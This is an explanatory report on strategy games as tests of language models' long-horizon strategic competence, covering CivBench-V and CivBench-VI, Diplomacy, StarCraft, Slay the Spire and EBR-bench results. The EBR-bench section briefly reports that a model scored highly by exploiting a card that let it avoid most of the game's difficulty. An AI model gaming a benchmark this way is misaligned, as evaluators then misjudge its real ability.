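# What commercial strategy games can and cannot reveal about AI long-horizon strategic competence

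## Why test an AI's strategic ability with a commercial game?

Researchers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play long strategy games. They connect a model to a game such as Civilization or Diplomacy, have it run an empire or a great power against several rivals, and study both the result and the record of its decisions. They hope to measure long-horizon strategic competence, which is the ability to choose, pursue and revise goals over hundreds of linked decisions, against other actors and with incomplete information. Governing, diplomacy and defence planning require a similar ability, and some of the people who build the tests work with governments. The games alone cannot show whether a model that plays well would also make a good adviser.

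Two unrelated tests are called CivBench, so this report distinguishes them by the number of the game they use. CivBench-V, from Chen, Cheng and colleagues' *CivBench* (2026), uses Civilization V. CivBench-VI, from Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues' *CivBench* (2026), uses Civilization VI.

### Three kinds of game

Civilization is a 4X game, in which players explore a map, expand across it, exploit its resources and eliminate or outdo their rivals. A player begins in the ancient world with almost nothing and founds cities, which produce buildings, soldiers, research and more settlers. Civilization VI has a map of about 4,000 hexagonal tiles, most of them hidden at the start, and 67 technologies to discover. A player can win in six ways: through science (which ends in a space programme), culture, military domination, religion or diplomacy, or by having the highest score when time runs out.

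Andrews and colleagues describe one turn of a model's game. On turn 87 of 330, the model is playing Scythia, which ranks second of four civilizations by score. It requests an overview of its treasury, research and ranking, then a list of its units, which includes a warning that a barbarian warrior is three tiles away and a settler, the unit that founds cities, has no guard. The model orders a horse archer to shoot the warrior, which cuts the warrior's health from 100 to 53. It then manages its other units and its cities' production, writes a diary entry that includes a plan to found a city two turns later, and ends the turn. Each order matters little by itself, but a city founded on turn 89 produces for the remaining 240 turns, and losing the settler to barbarians would delay everything that city would build.

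A grand-strategy game puts the player in charge of the economy, diplomacy and wars of a historical or invented state. In Europa Universalis IV, from the Swedish studio Paradox, the player picks one of several hundred states and guides it from 1444 to 1821 across a little over 3,000 provinces, as the historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* on his blog, ACOUP (2021). The states start out unequal, as they were in history. Time advances day by day instead of in Civilization-style turns, and the player pauses the game to move armies, offer alliances, set the budget or order public works. The game has no set condition for winning, though its rules push players towards conquest.

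Many choices in such a game take effect slowly and indirectly. In ACOUP's *Miscellania* (2025), Devereaux describes trying to turn the County of Holland into a republic in the newer Europa Universalis V. He first had to shift power from the nobles to the townspeople. Cloth workshops in the towns gradually give the townspeople more political weight, but the player must also cancel the nobles' old privileges, which reduces stability and risks unrest. The process can take a century or two of game time. After about 30 hours of play, he had advanced from 1337 to roughly 1450.

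Researchers do not always keep these two labels apart. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a system for playing Civilization, files that game under grand strategy.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European great power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, and the first to own 18 wins. The technology publication Every used these rules in *AI Diplomacy*, a contest it staged between language models. Each turn, the players first negotiate, and in full-press games they can freely send one another private messages. Then they all write secret orders, which take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea.

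Each unit has a strength of one, and each support adds one. Suppose Italy orders its army in Venice into Trieste, which an Austrian fleet occupies. The attack fails if the army is unsupported, because the strengths are equal. If a German army in neighbouring Tyrolia supports it, Italy attacks with two against one and the Austrian fleet has to leave. Germany may well have promised that support in a private message, but it can break the promise, and Italy finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed. The game has no dice, so a player who loses Trieste has misjudged another player.

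### How a language model plays

Programs that play strategy games are older than today's language models. *Terra Nova* (2025) traces learning systems for Civilization back to 2010, when one learned to switch between four ready-made styles of play. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reached the level of top human players in StarCraft II and Dota 2. Each of those systems trained at length for a single game. Current tests mostly use a general-purpose model without training it for the game, which is why people think the results might bear on the model's other work.

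A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its actions and stores its notes. Turn-based games suit this arrangement. In *CivRealm* (2024), Siyuan Qi and colleagues describe a test they built on Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. They point out that the game waits while the model works out its move, and that a model can negotiate in ordinary language, which is hard for programs that handle only numbers. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about history, war and politics.

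Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. The one in CivBench-VI gives the model 76 tools, each a command such as listing its units or attacking a tile, and ordinary code turns the game's reply into a few lines of text. The model sees only the game information it requests, so it may not notice that a rival is about to win. It also gets a playbook of advice, and it writes a diary entry at the end of every turn because it cannot keep a whole game in its working memory.

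CivBench-V gives the model a written report each turn and has the model make much broader decisions. The model picks a type of victory to aim for, a technology and a policy, and sets 34 numerical weights for matters such as offence, expansion and gold. The built-in AI, the rule-based computer opponent that ships with a game or a player-made modification (mod), then moves the soldiers and carries out the rest. Chen and colleagues compare this to real decision-makers, who seldom control the details of execution. They also concede that it is hard to know what a given weight, such as an offence setting of 75, will do.

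*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the Diplomacy board to the model unit by unit, with the nearest enemies and the nearest supply centres still to be won, and lists every legal move. The model keeps a private diary, and its relationship with each rival has a label, from enemy to ally. If a reply takes more than 30 seconds or contains an invalid order, the software tries again. If that also fails, the units hold.

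These design choices affect what each test measures. A model may lose in CivBench-VI because it planned badly, or because it planned well but forgot to check on its neighbour. Forgetting to check is much less of a danger in CivBench-V, where the model gets the report without asking for it, but a badly set weight can still make a sound plan fail.

### The parts of strategic competence

A win or loss after 300 turns reveals little about which decisions produced it, so it helps to break strategic ability into parts that researchers can check separately. Andrews and colleagues name four things a Civilization VI player must do: track plans, monitor rivals, manage competing objectives and revise strategy. Choosing the goal and dealing with other actors should also be listed as separate parts. The second of these is central to the game Diplomacy.

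| Part | What the record of a game can show |
|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Which kind of victory the player pursued, and whether its position favoured that kind |
| Allocating resources | How the player split production between settlers, armies, research and the rest |
| Watching rivals | How often the player looked up rivals' progress, and whether it looked in time |
| Keeping to a plan | Whether the next turns' actions match the plan in the diary |
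| Revising the plan | When the player changed its target, and how strong its position was by then |
| Dealing with other actors | Whether orders match promises, and how other players' attitudes shift |

*SAGA* attributes the difficulty of Civilization to the "common purse". Six areas of decision, from technology to war, all draw on what the cities can produce, so training a soldier uses production that could have gone toward a library. The feedback also comes late. A player who trains too many soldiers at turn 60 may not see the harm until turn 250, when thousands of other orders have also affected the result.

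Some parts of strategic competence conflict, such as sticking to a plan and knowing when to change it. A player who drops a plan may be unfocused or may have noticed that the plan no longer makes sense, and a count of abandoned plans doesn't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check what the player knew at the time. This is easier in a game than in most of life, because the harness can keep a complete log of what the model requested, what it received, and what it did next.

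### From a quiz on government to a game of Civilization

Liam Wilkinson, a co-author of CivBench-VI who builds AI for governments, turned to games after an ordinary test disappointed him. He was head of AI Incubation at the British government's Incubator for AI in November 2025, according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026), and now works at the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. In his essay *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (June 2026), he recalls first trying to measure how good AI was at government with GovBench, a set of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about UK legislation, parliamentary procedure and official guidance.

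The questions were easy for the models. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, scored 94% without any preparation. Wilkinson then spent three weeks training it further, which added 1.37 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 99.26%, getting about 26 questions wrong in the whole set. Wilkinson concluded that he had "measured recall and called it reasoning", and that picking the right option in a question about a parliamentary procedure is different from helping someone get a bill through that procedure.

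GovBench does seem to test recall, though the scores alone do not establish this. Once a model scores 99% on a test, the test is no longer useful for ranking strong models, but that can happen with a hard reasoning test too. The format is better evidence, because each GovBench question has a known answer and the response to one question does not affect the next.

Civilization differs on exactly those points, which is the core of Wilkinson's case for it. Early choices compound, and because there are six routes to victory, a player has to work out which to attempt before it can play any of them well. He sees policy the same way: a health policy that looks brilliant today might contribute to a housing crisis fifteen years later, and a trade deal that raises national income might weaken an industry that the country later needs in a war. He also cites an estimate, from similar environments, of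 10^166 possible actions in a single late-game turn. This is weaker support than the rest, because it explains why no player can check every option but doesn't show that the game resembles government.

The builder of Every's contest chose a game for a related reason, complaining that models now routinely ace tests once considered demanding. Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy is too open-ended for memorised answers to work, while its fixed rules still give an objective result. Memory may still help, though, since strategy guides are all over the internet and models have presumably read them. Andrews and colleagues accept this for Civilization but argue that every run still presents a new position, which the model has to handle during play. Commercial games are also practical because they come with a finished world and opponents. Volunteers have worked for more than a decade on the built-in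 AI of the mod behind CivBench-V.

None of this shows that skill in the game carries over to government. Chen and colleagues call Civilization V "a rich but game-specific environment" and warn against overgeneralizing their results to real-world competence. They note that the game treats civilizations as unified actors and presents history largely as a story of war. They also advise against using similar systems for real decisions at present, citing habits they observed in play, such as changing course only when already in trouble and, in some models, a fixation on nuclear weapons. Distrusting the games as evidence of skill is consistent with treating bad play as a reason for caution, if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the system.

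The CivBench-VI paper makes more cautious claims than Wilkinson's essay. It presents Civilization VI as a way to study how models behave when they must act through tools in a live situation, and it does not treat the game score as a measure of strategic competence.

### Two ways a test can be valid

Two terms from testing theory help explain the disagreement. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the real task that matters.

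A driving simulator that marks learners out of 100 has good construct validity if the mark mostly reflects how well they spot hazards and judge distances. Its construct validity is poor if people who play a lot of video games score highest because they are used to the controls. Criterion validity depends on whether the marks predict a real outcome, such as whether learners with high marks have fewer crashes over the next two years. A simulator could have good construct validity but poor criterion validity, because crashes also depend on alcohol, tiredness and phone use, which a half-hour simulator test does not capture. A measure can also help predict crashes without measuring skill, as a driver's age does.

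The construct question for Civilization is whether winning reflects the six abilities in the table, or familiarity with the tools and skill at beating one particular computer opponent. A game's log can help answer it. Chen and colleagues report a check of "construct validity" in a narrower sense. They trained statistical models to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game, then looked at whether those estimates relied on sensible signals, such as the gap in technology between players. This is a useful check on the estimates, but it doesn't show whether success at Civilization amounts to strategic competence in general.

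Answering the criterion question requires evidence from outside the game. Researchers would have to score a range of models on both real policy problems and Civilization or Diplomacy, then check whether the better players gave better advice. For drivers, crash records provide the real-world measure. Foreign policy advice has no equally clear record, because its effects may take decades to appear and depend on many other factors.

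## How well do current AI models play long strategy games?

In April 2026, the best language models in CivBench-V played Civilization V about as well as the built-in AI, and none played consistently better. Newer models have done very well at some other long games, mostly ones without opponents. In StarCraft, they still lose heavily to the strongest human-written programs.

### Seven models in Civilization V

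Chen and colleagues ran 307 eight-player games on an Earth-like map. They tested seven language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and five from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5). Most games included two or three of these models, and the built-in AI filled the remaining seats. Each model played in two versions, making 14 setups in total. One version read the whole report on the state of the game, while the other received parts of it as briefings from a second, weaker model.

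The built-in AI handles the tactics in all 14, so a model that set strategy badly might still do fairly well. To find out how well, Chen and colleagues built a "null agent", which keeps the strategic settings at their baseline and picks technologies and policies at random while the built-in AI handles the tactics. In 50 additional games, four null agents played against four copies of the full built-in AI.

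Each setup then received an Elo rating, a number fitted from head-to-head results. The gap between two ratings gives the share of games in which the higher-rated player should come out ahead:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The built-in AI is rated 1500 and the null agent 1339. With this 161-point gap, the built-in AI's expected share against the null agent is 1/(1 + 10^(−161/400)), or about 72%.

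A typical game has one winner and seven losers, so Chen and colleagues ranked all eight players by their estimated chances of victory over the course of the game. The 72% means that the built-in AI should rank above the null agent in about 72 games out of 100, whoever wins.

| Player | Rating | Expected share of games ranked above the built-in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, with briefings | 1503 | 50% |
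| Built-in AI | 1500 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no briefings | 1497 | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5, with briefings | 1496 | 49% |
| MiniMax M2.5, with briefings | 1491 | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5, no briefings | 1436 | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5, no briefings | 1421 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with briefings | 1398 | 36% |
| Null agent | 1339 | 28% |

The four best setups perform too similarly to the built-in AI for these games to show which plays better. The other ten play worse than the built-in AI, but all of them beat the null agent. Sonnet 4.5 with briefings performs closer to the null agent than to the built-in AI.

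The bottom row of the table shows that a player with randomly chosen technologies and policies still ranks above the full built-in AI in more than a quarter of games. Competent tactics and luck can be enough to outrank it, so a model's results in CivBench-V only partly reflect its strategy.

How impressive a tie is depends on how well the built-in AI plays. Chen and colleagues call the tie a nontrivial achievement because the models had only minimal instructions and their opponent had been refined over many years. But no people took part, and computer opponents in this kind of game often need large advantages to keep up with human players (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Vox Deorum*). Although the mod's AI is much better than the original game's, a tie with it is still weak evidence of expert play.

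Some models look much stronger when they are rated only on games where they mostly pursued one kind of victory. Kimi K2.5 with briefings reaches 1612 in military domination games. MiniMax M2.5 without briefings rates higher still in diplomacy games, at 1713 in one place in Chen and colleagues' paper and about 1660 in another. These ratings rest on only 17 and 15 games, which is very few given that Qwen 3.5's overall rating without briefings started at about 1550 and had dropped to around 1425 after 50 to 60 games. The models also chose when to pursue each goal, so MiniMax M2.5 may have turned to diplomacy mainly when it was going well, which would raise the rating without any special diplomatic skill.

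### What the models tried to do

Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its game time pursuing a science victory, and 78% when it had briefings. An even split between science, culture, diplomacy and domination would give each goal 25%. GPT-OSS-120B with briefings spent just over half its time on diplomacy, and MiniMax M2.5 divided most of its time between culture and domination.

Sonnet 4.5's preference for science victories helped it little. Both versions of the model played in the same games, and they committed heavily to science in nearly 90% of the 28 games. Competing for the same victory lowered the chances of both. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model may be better at another kind of victory. MiniMax M2.5 without briefings showed a similar mismatch, usually choosing culture although its best rating came from diplomacy.

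Most of the models changed their target two to six times a game, compared with almost twenty times for the built-in, rule-based AI. The models usually changed target when they were already losing, with an estimated chance of victory well below the one in eight that each of eight equal players would have. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure to take the initiative or a kind of persistence that the built-in AI lacks.

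Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Once one player pulls ahead and has, for example, a 60% chance of winning, the other seven share the remaining 40% and average less than 6% each. Most players are therefore below one in eight for much of the game, and even changes made at random moments would usually fall in a losing position. The comparison with the built-in AI is better evidence, because the same arithmetic applies to it and the models' changes still come in worse positions. But that comparison doesn't show whether an earlier change would have helped. To study such questions, Chen and colleagues suggest loading the same saved position for several players and comparing what each does with it.

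These habits seem to depend more on the model than on how it receives information. Chen and colleagues recorded how often each model switched from one particular goal to another, such as from culture to domination. The switching patterns of a model's two versions had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match, while those of different models had a correlation of 0.07. Briefings could still shift the balance between goals. DeepSeek V3.2 spent 27% of its time on diplomacy without them and 47% with them.

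This makes the profiles useful even though the ratings are close. Two models with nearly equal ratings may play quite differently, and someone choosing between them would want to know that one aims for a science victory in almost any position.

### Dividing the work

CivBench-V leaves tactics to the built-in AI because language models had failed at full games when they had to do everything. In the Freeciv test CivRealm, researchers tried both language models and programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. According to *Vox Deorum*, the trained programs did reasonably well in short exercises, but in full games they produced too many units, which raised the score quickly and left too little for growth. The language models had better broad plans but struggled with defence, crises and balancing the economy. Neither could reliably survive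 to the end.

Long strategy games are hard for language models partly because they require so many decisions. By the middle of a Civilization V game, a player may have around ten cities and fifty units, all of which need orders. A model that handles each of them separately is slow and expensive, and every order is another chance to make a mistake.

*Vox Deorum* describes an earlier version of the system on which CivBench-V ran. In this version, the model chose from the built-in AI's existing strategies. One of these, "LosingMoney", makes the built-in AI less likely to expand its army and more likely to construct buildings that earn gold. Chen and colleagues tested two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, with a simple prompt in 2,327 complete games. Both survived nearly every game, and their win rates and scores were statistically tied with those of the built-in AI.

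The near-perfect survival is a large change from CivRealm, but much of it must be due to the built-in AI, which did the fighting. The tie also looks less secure after CivBench-V, where neither version of GPT-OSS-120B was among the four setups that matched the built-in AI. CivBench-V used different opponents and a different measure of success, and it had the model set numerical weights rather than choose from a list of strategies that experts had already tuned. Choosing from a list is probably easier, so the same model could do worse on CivBench-V without being a worse strategist.

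*SAGA* has the language model control everything, as CivRealm did, but divides the work. A central planner writes separate plans for areas such as city production and the army. Six specialist controllers, all running on the same underlying model, turn the plans into orders. Ordinary code converts map coordinates into short sentences about distance, direction and threats, because language models can't reliably work these out from pairs of numbers.

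An agent that plans everything in a single piece of text tends to overreact when an enemy army approaches. It replaces its plans for granaries and marketplaces with plans for soldiers, and falls behind over the long run. *SAGA* separates the military plan from the city plan, so the same threat can change the first without changing the second. On the CivRealm test, the system had a higher average final score than five other language-model agents. City development was the only area where it was significantly ahead of all five.

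*SAGA* can also carry lessons from one game to the next. After each game, a language model notes which decisions led to the result, and the planner reads these notes before the next game. On four maps, the fifth game had a better score than the first. Nobody retrained the model between games, so the improvement came from the notes. These results show that part of what looks like poor strategic judgement comes from how the software organises the model's work. *SAGA*'s rivals were all language-model agents too, so its lead over them does not show how it would fare against a good human player.

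All this work used Civilization or a free remake of it. At the end of 2025, there was little evidence on grand-strategy games in the stricter sense, such as Europa Universalis. In a preliminary review for *Vox Deorum*, Chen and colleagues found only two earlier papers on language models in either Civilization-style or grand-strategy games: CivRealm and a study using Unciv, a remake of Civilization V. In the Unciv study, the language model handled only diplomacy, and simplified rules made conquest the only way to win. Success in Civilization might not predict success in Europa Universalis, where players have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

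### Newer models in StarCraft

The models in CivBench-V are old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic, for example, has gone from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and now has stronger models in its Opus and Fable series. Results from other games give some idea of how much models have improved, but they can't be used to rate the newer ones at Civilization.

StarCraft: Brood War is the closest of these games to Civilization because each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. However, it runs in real time, and a match lasts minutes instead of hundreds of turns.

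In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each of nine models one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game. Each model started with a skeleton bot that could only mine. The model could play practice matches, read the logs and rewrite the bot's code, but after the hour ended the bot played without the model's help. McPheeters repeated this five times per model and tested every bot against the same 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive bots written by people.

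OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly tied behind them, with average win rates between 37% and 39%. Against three of the strongest human-written bots (Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain), Astra's bots won only 7% of their games.

The 7% is a harsh comparison because one hour is very little time to match those bots. It also partly measures programming, since the model makes its strategic choices in advance and writes them into code. The scores correlate with results on a test of olympiad programming problems, but weakly with a widely used index of general ability, on which Astra only ties for fourth among the nine models.

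How the models spent the hour reveals more about their judgement. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began doing so early, while their bots were still losing. Several weaker models rarely or never did. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, reaching 37% after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Practising against opponents that are likely to win is a sensible way to find flaws in a plan, but McPheeters's figures do not prove that it caused the higher scores. Better models may both practise more sensibly and write better code.

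Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* matched models against one another in 171 games. Astra at its highest reasoning setting won all 18 of its games. Swerdlow still judged that no model played beyond beginner level, and that a human beginner who knew one simple early attack would have beaten them all.

Speed explains some of this. Older models played StarCraft as if it were turn-based, and opponents destroyed them while they were still reasoning. In one game, xAI's Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a fighting unit. Several systems sent a lone worker across the map to harass the enemy's workers, which worked surprisingly often because the other model would spend dozens of seconds working out a response.

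Slow thinking would not put a model at the same disadvantage in Civilization, where the game waits for the player. Swerdlow also saw mistakes that had less to do with speed. OpenAI's models often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control, but these hardly communicated. The army-control subagent had not been told that the others were building towards a larger force, and it kept sending new units into battle one at a time. *SAGA* had gained from separate plans under one planner, but in Swerdlow's matches the separation did harm because the parts were too poorly coordinated.

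### Long games without rivals

The newer models are far stronger in several games that have no rival players. In Slay the Spire, a player climbs a tower through card battles and adds cards to a deck along the way. An early card choice can decide a much later battle, and losing one battle ends the attempt. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on the game through its ordinary screen. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, up from barely being able to beat the game a few months earlier.

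GPT-6 Astra won 98% of attempts at base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% at the hardest difficulty, and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% of attempts at that level.

Bad luck with the cards cannot explain most of these defeats, because other players win under similar conditions. In *Amber Eye*, a programmer who publishes as 8e9f trained a specialised program from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month. After 13.8 million practice games, it won 90 of 100 games on a top difficulty setting with one of the game's characters. The program can only play Slay the Spire. Astra had no such training, which helps explain why its results are worse but also makes them more informative about general ability.

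Models may play Slay the Spire partly from memory, because the game is nearly a decade old and their training data includes a lot about it. Epoch therefore tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of attempts at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players. This result makes it unlikely that Astra's success in the first game came only from memory. Astra's win rate was higher in the sequel than in the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the increase does not mean that Astra plays the new game better.

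Current models have also worked towards a single goal for long periods in Minecraft and NetHack. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents had no assigned roles and divided the work among themselves. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after a little over 27 hours. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. The model built its own harness and had access to the game's source code.

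These results make it hard to argue that language models are in general unable to keep to a plan over thousands of steps, which is one part of long-horizon strategic competence. But the Ender Dragon doesn't form alliances or study the agents' weaknesses. The agents could also die hundreds of times and carry on, whereas a Civilization player that loses its best cities may never recover in that game.

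### Learning from one game to the next

Epoch AI chose a more obscure game to find out whether models improve with practice. Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played almost entirely with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness and completes missions. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening five days of the campaign ten times. The first eight attempts are for learning, and the score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of the last two. The model can keep notes, which are its main way to carry lessons from one attempt to the next.

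In Epoch AI's first results, published in July 2026, models did not improve over as many as 30 attempts and scored far below an expert human player's 20 out of 21. The organisation then recruited 15 people with varying experience of games from its researchers' personal and professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high scores, and gave them the same rules and number of attempts as the models. Two dropped out early, and Epoch AI excluded their results.

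In September, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than earlier models, largely because it found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch has since banned that card. Since Astra's release, frontier models have on average scored above the median human participant and have occasionally matched the best.

A model can score highly because it played well from the start rather than because it learned, so Epoch compares its score after ten attempts with its score in a separate run of only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, while other leading models gained two or three. More recently, Ou named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

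The comparison with people is rougher than that title suggests. People can't be made to forget a game and start again, so Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between each participant's first two attempts and their scored ones. Participants knew the early attempts wouldn't count and may have used them to explore, which would exaggerate their later improvement. The human sample was also small, at 13 people. Even so, the July finding that models do not learn from repeated play is out of date. CivBench-V does not measure this kind of learning, because its players carry no memory from one game to the next.

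## What do records of play show about attention and follow-through?

In CivBench-VI, models checked on their rivals less often than the instructions advised, and they carried out little more than half of what they planned. The evidence comes from a small set of games and does not show that better habits would have led to more wins.

Andrews and colleagues analysed 23 complete games from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi K2.5 played one, always alone against the built-in AI. The models won only three games, too few to rank them, so the paper focuses on how they behaved. The records include the game state each turn, every tool call and the model's reflections, and are public on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

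### What the model can see

A person playing Civilization VI sees the map, the moving units and the notifications without asking, while a model sees only what it requests. Wilkinson's *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* describes a game in which the model plays Poland. On turn 150, the four-line overview lists its gold, research, three cities and four units, but not the Sumerian soldier two tiles away, which appears only if the model also asks for a list of its units. Wilkinson calls this kind of blindness the "sensorium effect".

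The same query in the same position always returns the same text, so Andrews and colleagues can tell whether a model that missed a fact had no way to learn it or could have learned it with a single call.

Every model receives a playbook of more than 200 lines, which the developers refined over ten games. It includes the warning "You only know what you explicitly query" and is meant to make up for that limitation. It recommends having four or five cities by turn 100. Every 20 turns, the model should check its diplomatic relations, the spread of religions and every player's progress towards all six kinds of victory. Earlier versions contained firm orders, such as to spend gold whenever the treasury passed 500, but the version used in these games mostly gives advice.

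The model's diary has five fields: what happened, how the model compares with its rivals, any trouble with the tools, its plans for the next five to ten turns, and its predictions. Because the plans are specific, a researcher can compare them with the model's later actions.

### How often the models checked on rivals

The Proactive Monitoring Rate (PMR) is the share of a model's calls that it spends on watching the wider strategic situation:

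PMR = strategic monitoring calls / all non-infrastructure calls

PMR is the share of a model's calls that are monitoring calls, such as those that check diplomatic relations or progress towards victory. The total excludes infrastructure calls, such as the one that ends a turn. If a model makes 5,400 calls in a game, of which 400 are infrastructure and 75 are monitoring, its PMR is 75/5,000, or 1.5%.

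Monitoring calls made up between 0.96% and 2.13% of all calls across the four model families. These rates are hard to interpret by themselves, because moving units and running cities take up most of the calls in any game. A model that made all three recommended checks every 20 turns for 300 turns would make 45 monitoring calls, or 0.9% of 5,000 calls. Andrews and colleagues accept that a higher rate is not necessarily better, since some monitoring is wasted effort.

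The time between checks is clearer evidence. The models looked up progress towards victory between 3.7 and 10 times a game on average, or once every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook recommended every 20. But by turn 100 Claude and GPT averaged 4.67 cities and Gemini averaged four, all within the playbook's recommended range, so the models had not simply ignored it. Perhaps expansion is easier to remember because the need for more cities comes up whenever the model decides what to build, while nothing in ordinary play prompts it to check a rival's progress.

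Andrews and colleagues then examined the 20 defeats. They counted a warning as detectable if a check would have revealed a rival's approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end. All 20 defeats met this condition. In eight of them, the model made no such check in the last 20 turns. (The paper's first abstract gave the number as seven.)

| Model | Detectable defeats | Checked in the last 20 turns | Did not check |
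|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Eight misses out of 20 is roughly what one would expect from checks this far apart. If a model checks every 30 turns and the game can end at any point between two checks, it will have made no check in the last 20 turns a third of the time. If it checks every 75 turns, that rises to 73%. The actual figure, 40%, lies between these. The models therefore don't seem to have checked much more often as the end approached, and their PMR did not rise late in the game either.

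The table also gives reason for caution about the value of checking, because in 12 of the defeats the model did check during the last 20 turns. Twenty turns may be too late to stop a rival that has spent 200 turns preparing its victory. A model that last checked 25 turns before the end also counts as having missed the warning, even if it had already seen the danger.

### How often they did what they planned

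The second measure has the confusing name Reflection–Action Gap, or RAG@10, although a higher score means a smaller gap. It is the share of the commitments in a diary entry that the model carries out within ten turns, with half credit for partial execution:

RAG@10 = (executed + 0.5 × partly executed) / all commitments

Suppose a model writes that it will found a city, build a library, move three archers to the border and check its rivals' progress. Ten turns later, it has founded the city, built the library and moved only some of the archers to the border, but it has not checked on its rivals. With half credit for the archers, its score is (2 + 0.5)/4, or 62.5%.

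Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8%. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is not a reliable ranking. Kimi made too few commitments to include. The plans that models left undone included "Found second city", "Build campuses in new cities" and "Check victory progress".

Andrews and colleagues scored the same commitments over different periods to check whether some of these plans were merely late. The combined score was 40.8% after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. The last ten turns added less than six points, so delay explains only a small part of the shortfall. After twenty turns, the models had done nothing that counted towards 27.5% of their commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3%.

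These findings come from 142 commitments in 27 diary entries from 13 games. Andrews and colleagues chose the entries to cover the early, middle and late game, not at random. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the commitments and judged whether the player had kept them. One author independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with Haiku on 92, so the labels are fairly trustworthy. The sample size is a bigger worry. Commitments from the same game are likely to succeed or fail together, for example when a war disrupts all of them, but the published margins of error treat each one as independent.

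### Portugal and Korea

These lapses can combine in a single game. In one that Wilkinson describes, a Claude model playing Portugal was ahead midway through. Its trade network dominated the map, it had allies on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory. A player wins this way by collecting points, many of them from votes in an assembly of all the civilizations.

France, meanwhile, was heading for a culture victory, which depends on attracting tourists from the other civilizations. French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns before the model recognised the threat. By then it had no peaceful way to stop France. Its countermeasures did not work, partly because its tools failed. On turn 305, it used two nuclear weapons to destroy the French city of Toulouse.

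France won anyway, through diplomacy rather than culture. The model had been so focused on France's cultural threat that it lost the race it had been close to winning itself.

The late discovery of France's cultural progress fits the pattern of infrequent checks. The second mistake is different because the victory progress report covers every route at once, so a model that uses it to follow France's culture also receives France's diplomatic standing. The model playing Portugal needed to track more than one threat, and requesting the report more often would not have been enough if it read only the part about culture.

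Neither of the paper's measures would detect this. A single check in the last 20 turns would be enough for the game to count as "checked", however the model interpreted the answer. If the diary had contained a plan to bomb Toulouse, carrying it out would have raised the model's follow-through score.

In another game, a model playing Korea believed that it led the world in science when it was in fact last. The tools make this mistake easy because the overview reports the player's own scientific output but not its rivals', so a model can see its output rise for a hundred turns without learning that everyone else's has risen faster. The model may also have relied on general knowledge that Korea is strong in science, since Civilization VI gives it science bonuses. A mistaken belief like this can spoil a game even when the model carries out every plan in its diary, because those plans pursue a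 victory it has little chance of winning.

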